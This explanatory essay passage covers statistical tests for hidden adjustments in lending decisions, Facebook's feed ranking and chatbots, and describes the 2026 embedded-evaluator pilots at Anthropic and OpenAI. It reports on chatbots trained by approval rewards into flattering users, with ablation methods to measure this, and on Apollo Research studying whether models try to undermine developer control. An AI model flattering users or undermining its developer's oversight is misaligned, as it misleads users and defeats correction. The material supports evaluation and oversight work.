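The low forecasts may have improved later. In *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts made between 2008 and 2010 by The Weather Channel, the National Weather Service and another company. According to a summary of the data, *TWC Southeast*, it rained 17% of the time when The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain in the south-eastern states. But that figure combines forecasts for different numbers of days ahead, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier 5.5%.

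### Cases near the cut-off

A test can also focus on the cases that a rule only just accepted or refused. If a lender's cut-off comes from a break-even risk of 7%, loans recorded at just under 7% should default at about that rate. If they default at 10%, the lender has understated their risk, the economy has worsened or something else has gone wrong. U.S. Bank ran this kind of test when it investigated transactions just below its alert threshold.

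Few cases lie that close to a cut-off, so these tests need a lot of data. With 300 loans just below 7%, the lender would expect 21 defaults. Thirty defaults would be the same default rate as in the example with 1,000 loans, but only two standard errors more than expected.

Borderline cases can also show whether a lender treats two groups differently. Suppose it secretly lowers its estimates of default risk for applicants in one region. The applicants it barely approves there will be riskier than those it barely approves elsewhere. But if the region also has many very safe borrowers, its average default rate could still be lower, and comparing averages would wrongly suggest that the lender is stricter there.

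Will Dobbie and colleagues applied such a test to a high-cost lender in Britain in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2021). The lender assigned applicants to loan examiners more or less at random, and some examiners were more lenient than others. The extra applicants whom the lenient examiners approved were therefore the marginal ones. Among them, immigrants and older people brought in more long-run profit than other applicants, which means the examiners had been too strict with those groups. The difference disappeared under the short-run measure that the company used to judge its examiners. The examiners seem to have been meeting their target in a way that hurt both the company's profits and the people they refused.

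Changes made to individual cases may leave a different trace, called bunching. If about 400 applicants fall in each band of 0.2 percentage points, but 620 are recorded between 6.8% and 7.0% and only 180 between 7.0% and 7.2%, someone has probably moved about 220 applicants across the 7% line. There can be innocent explanations, such as applicants asking for smaller loans after learning that they would not qualify. The excess is more suspicious if it follows the cut-off when the lender moves it, as the loan officers' repeated attempts did at the European bank. A uniform offset doesn't cause bunching, because it moves everyone, so the lack of a spike is not evidence for or against such an offset.

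### People who were refused

Tests based on outcomes have a large gap, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. An offset that increases lending is therefore easier to study than one that reduces it. The lender can count defaults on the extra loans made under the first, but it has no repayment records to show whether the extra refusals under the second were a mistake.

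Suppose a cautious bank multiplies everyone's odds of default by 1.5. Someone with a true risk of 6.9% is recorded at 10% and refused a loan. The bank could detect this offset from the people it approved, because borrowers recorded at 6% would default only about 4% of the time. But if it had raised the estimates only of people near the cut-off for approval, pushing them all above it, none of those people would get a loan, and the estimates for the people who did would look calibrated.

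Applicants whom a branch manager approved against the rule are probably better risks than those who stayed refused, because the manager may have known something favourable about them that was not on the form. Their outcomes therefore can't stand in for the missing outcomes of the refused applicants.

The most reliable solution is to approve a small random sample of the people the rule would refuse. If the sample is 200 people with an average default risk of 12%, the lender can expect to lose about 5 on each loan of 100, or 1,000 in total. The sample would measure their default rate to within about 4.5 percentage points, enough to detect a large offset but not a small one. A fraud team can get similar evidence more cheaply by having investigators check a random sample of blocked payments while they stay blocked.

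### Facebook's ranking changes during an election study

Outsiders generally don't have the model's estimates or the outcomes. For a social media feed, they can set up test accounts that differ in one respect, such as the political pages they follow, and compare the posts each account gets. They also need pairs of identical accounts to measure how much feeds differ by chance. If identical accounts share only 80% of their posts, an overlap of 75% between two different accounts is weak evidence that the difference between them affected their feeds. Test accounts lack the years of history that shape a real person's feed.

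Studying the effect on real users is harder. CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) explains that such experiments generally need the platform's cooperation, which researchers rarely get. Browser extensions let researchers run some of these experiments without the platform's help.

Even when a platform cooperates with researchers, its unannounced adjustments can change what an experiment measures. Between 24 September and 23 December 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment with Meta's help, which *Science* published in July 2023. They moved a random group of Facebook users to a chronological feed and left the others with the normal ranking. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one.

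But the ranking changed during the study. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) report in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes around the November election to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. They used a separate Meta dataset to count views of news from more than a thousand outlets, and found that the share going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

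The emergency period covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days. If the changes reduced untrustworthy content in the ranked feed by 24% on those days, a rough calculation suggests that without them the ranked feed would have had about 32% less such content than the chronological one, instead of 41%. The two studies defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues also caution that their period doesn't match the experiment's exactly and that a surge in election misinformation could have affected their estimate. The calculation doesn't show whether the changes influenced the experiment's findings on political attitudes.

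Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. In a statement quoted in Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*, they replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time. They had also acknowledged in their article that a different ranking might have given different results. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about the emergency measures. Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. The editor of Science thought readers needed a warning but no correction was warranted, according to Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*.

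Both sides' accounts could be true, because a researcher couldn't learn from Facebook's public announcement of emergency measures what changed in the control group on a given day. The exact effects and timing of most of the 63 changes are still not public. With a dated list, Guess and colleagues could have reported the weeks before and after the changes separately. A later critique, *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, makes the broader complaint that when academics depend on a platform's own data and categories, others can't easily replicate their findings.

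A business target may explain why the measures ended. Bagchi and colleagues cite claims by some Facebook employees, reported in a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, that the company withdrew the measures for the sake of growth. Unlike the 24% drop, Meta's internal experiments would test that claim if they compared user numbers with and without the measures.

### Detecting a change in a chatbot

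Outsiders can test a chatbot for changes by sending it the same questions on different dates. They have to compare many answers, because a chatbot's wording is partly random and a single changed answer proves little. Suppose a chatbot refuses 60 of 500 borderline requests in March and 95 of 500 in April. The refusal rate has risen from 12% to 19%, a difference of about 3.1 standard errors. A tester who tracks a hundred such measures every week needs stronger evidence, since some of them will show large changes by chance.

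Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin developed a more general test in *Model Equality Testing* (2025). It takes several answers to each prompt from two sources and measures how similar the wording is. If answers from different sources resemble each other less than answers from the same source do, the two sources are probably not running the same model in the same way. They tested 31 services that sold access to Meta's Llama models, whose original versions anyone can download, and found that 11 gave a different distribution of answers from the originals. Compressing a model to save money could cause such a difference, but the test cannot show whether it did.

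This method works well for Llama because the original is public. Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic has a reference copy of their main commercial models, so a tester can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones.

A company can also make a change hard to detect by applying it to only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Will Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on a service's text were unreliable against such mixing. If a tenth of requests in the refusal example went to the stricter model, the overall rate would rise by 0.7 points instead of 7, and the tester would need about a hundred times as many answers to be equally sure.

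A positive result does not show what caused the change, because a new system prompt or a stricter classifier can look like a new model, as Fable 5's classifier did to some users.

### Targets trained into a chatbot

A developer can remove a classifier or a system prompt and rerun old requests, much as a lender can remove an offset. It cannot do this with a reward for thumbs-up clicks, because after training the reward no longer exists as a separate number that can be set to zero. Training uses the rewards to adjust a very large number of internal values, which also hold the model's grammar and its knowledge of medicine.

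The developer can compare versions of the model instead. The simplest method is to give the same questions to the versions saved before and after a stage of training. This shows the effect of the whole stage. But if the stage included a reward for approval, new example answers and a change to the chatbot's memory, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

To isolate the effect of one reward, the developer has to repeat the training without it and keep everything else the same, which researchers call an ablation. Training is partly random, so one run of each kind is not enough. If three models trained with the thumbs-up reward agree inappropriately with users in 23%, 24% and 26% of cases, and three trained without it do so in 17%, 18% and 20%, the reward is very probably responsible for most of the difference. If the two sets of results overlapped, the developer would need more runs.

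Removing one reward at a time can mislead in the same way as rerunning loans with two adjustments. In the earlier example, rewards for thumbs-up clicks and for warmth each had a weight of 0.3, and the flattering answer outscored the candid one only when both were included. Removing either reward would put the candid answer ahead, so each would seem to have caused all of the flattery. The developer would have to train versions with neither reward, each reward alone, and both.

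Running this test on a large model is expensive. A developer could repeat only the last part of training or use a smaller model, but a reward may affect a larger model differently. The experiment with "Love" reactions shows that such comparisons are possible on a live service.

Another method applies the calibration test to a chatbot by comparing its stated confidence with its accuracy. In an early example, OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the model's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice test matched its accuracy closely before the later stages of training, but much less closely afterwards. The test doesn't show which reward caused the change, and the cause may not involve a business target.

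A developer or an outsider can better isolate the effect of flattery by changing only whether the user seems to want a favorable answer. Suppose a chatbot gives a new restaurant a 30% chance of surviving three years when a user describes it as a stranger's plan, but 55% when the user presents the same plan as their own. The lower figure isn't necessarily right, since the chatbot might be biased against strangers' plans. Comparing both sets of answers with the known outcomes of a large sample of restaurants would show which set was better calibrated. That would measure the chatbot's flattery, but it wouldn't show that a growth target caused it.

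### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies hold the records that could show the cause, such as reward weights and the reasons for releasing one version over another. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to let independent evaluators work on their premises. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can watch models during training, follow the decisions about how the company builds and deploys them, and speak to employees. It also says there are no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

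METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes these terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

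The redactions can be extensive. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment drew on about fifteen interviews and on internal data about benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined on 4 December to give the committee the unredacted report, because the missing information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify.

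Evidence about business targets could have the same problem. Anthropic considers training information commercially sensitive, and a reward weight seems to qualify. METR might be able to publish a conclusion that a reward increased flattery, but not the numbers behind it.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and describes the subjects of their assessments as alignment (whether models behave as intended), safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

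The most detailed terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to review some of OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour. They can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released. They can also read the models' unedited reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about unreleased models. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.

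That restriction matters for questions like the one about HH, the version of GPT-4o that users preferred in OpenAI's tests. Comparing a released version with the candidates it beat would include unreleased models, so Transluce could not publish the most useful part of the comparison.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six people spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. One of the pilot's four topics is whether training encourages this. Studying that should involve looking at how training rewards affect behaviour. A test for growth targets would need to do the same, but Apollo Research is looking for a different kind of behaviour.

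Neither pilot lists daily-user goals or rewards for user approval among its subjects. Either could come up indirectly, for example if Transluce reviewed a test for manipulation and found that a reward for approval had made the results worse. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will report what it requested and what OpenAI declined. If Transluce asked for the records of why OpenAI chose one version of a chatbot over another, the public would at least learn whether OpenAI had agreed.
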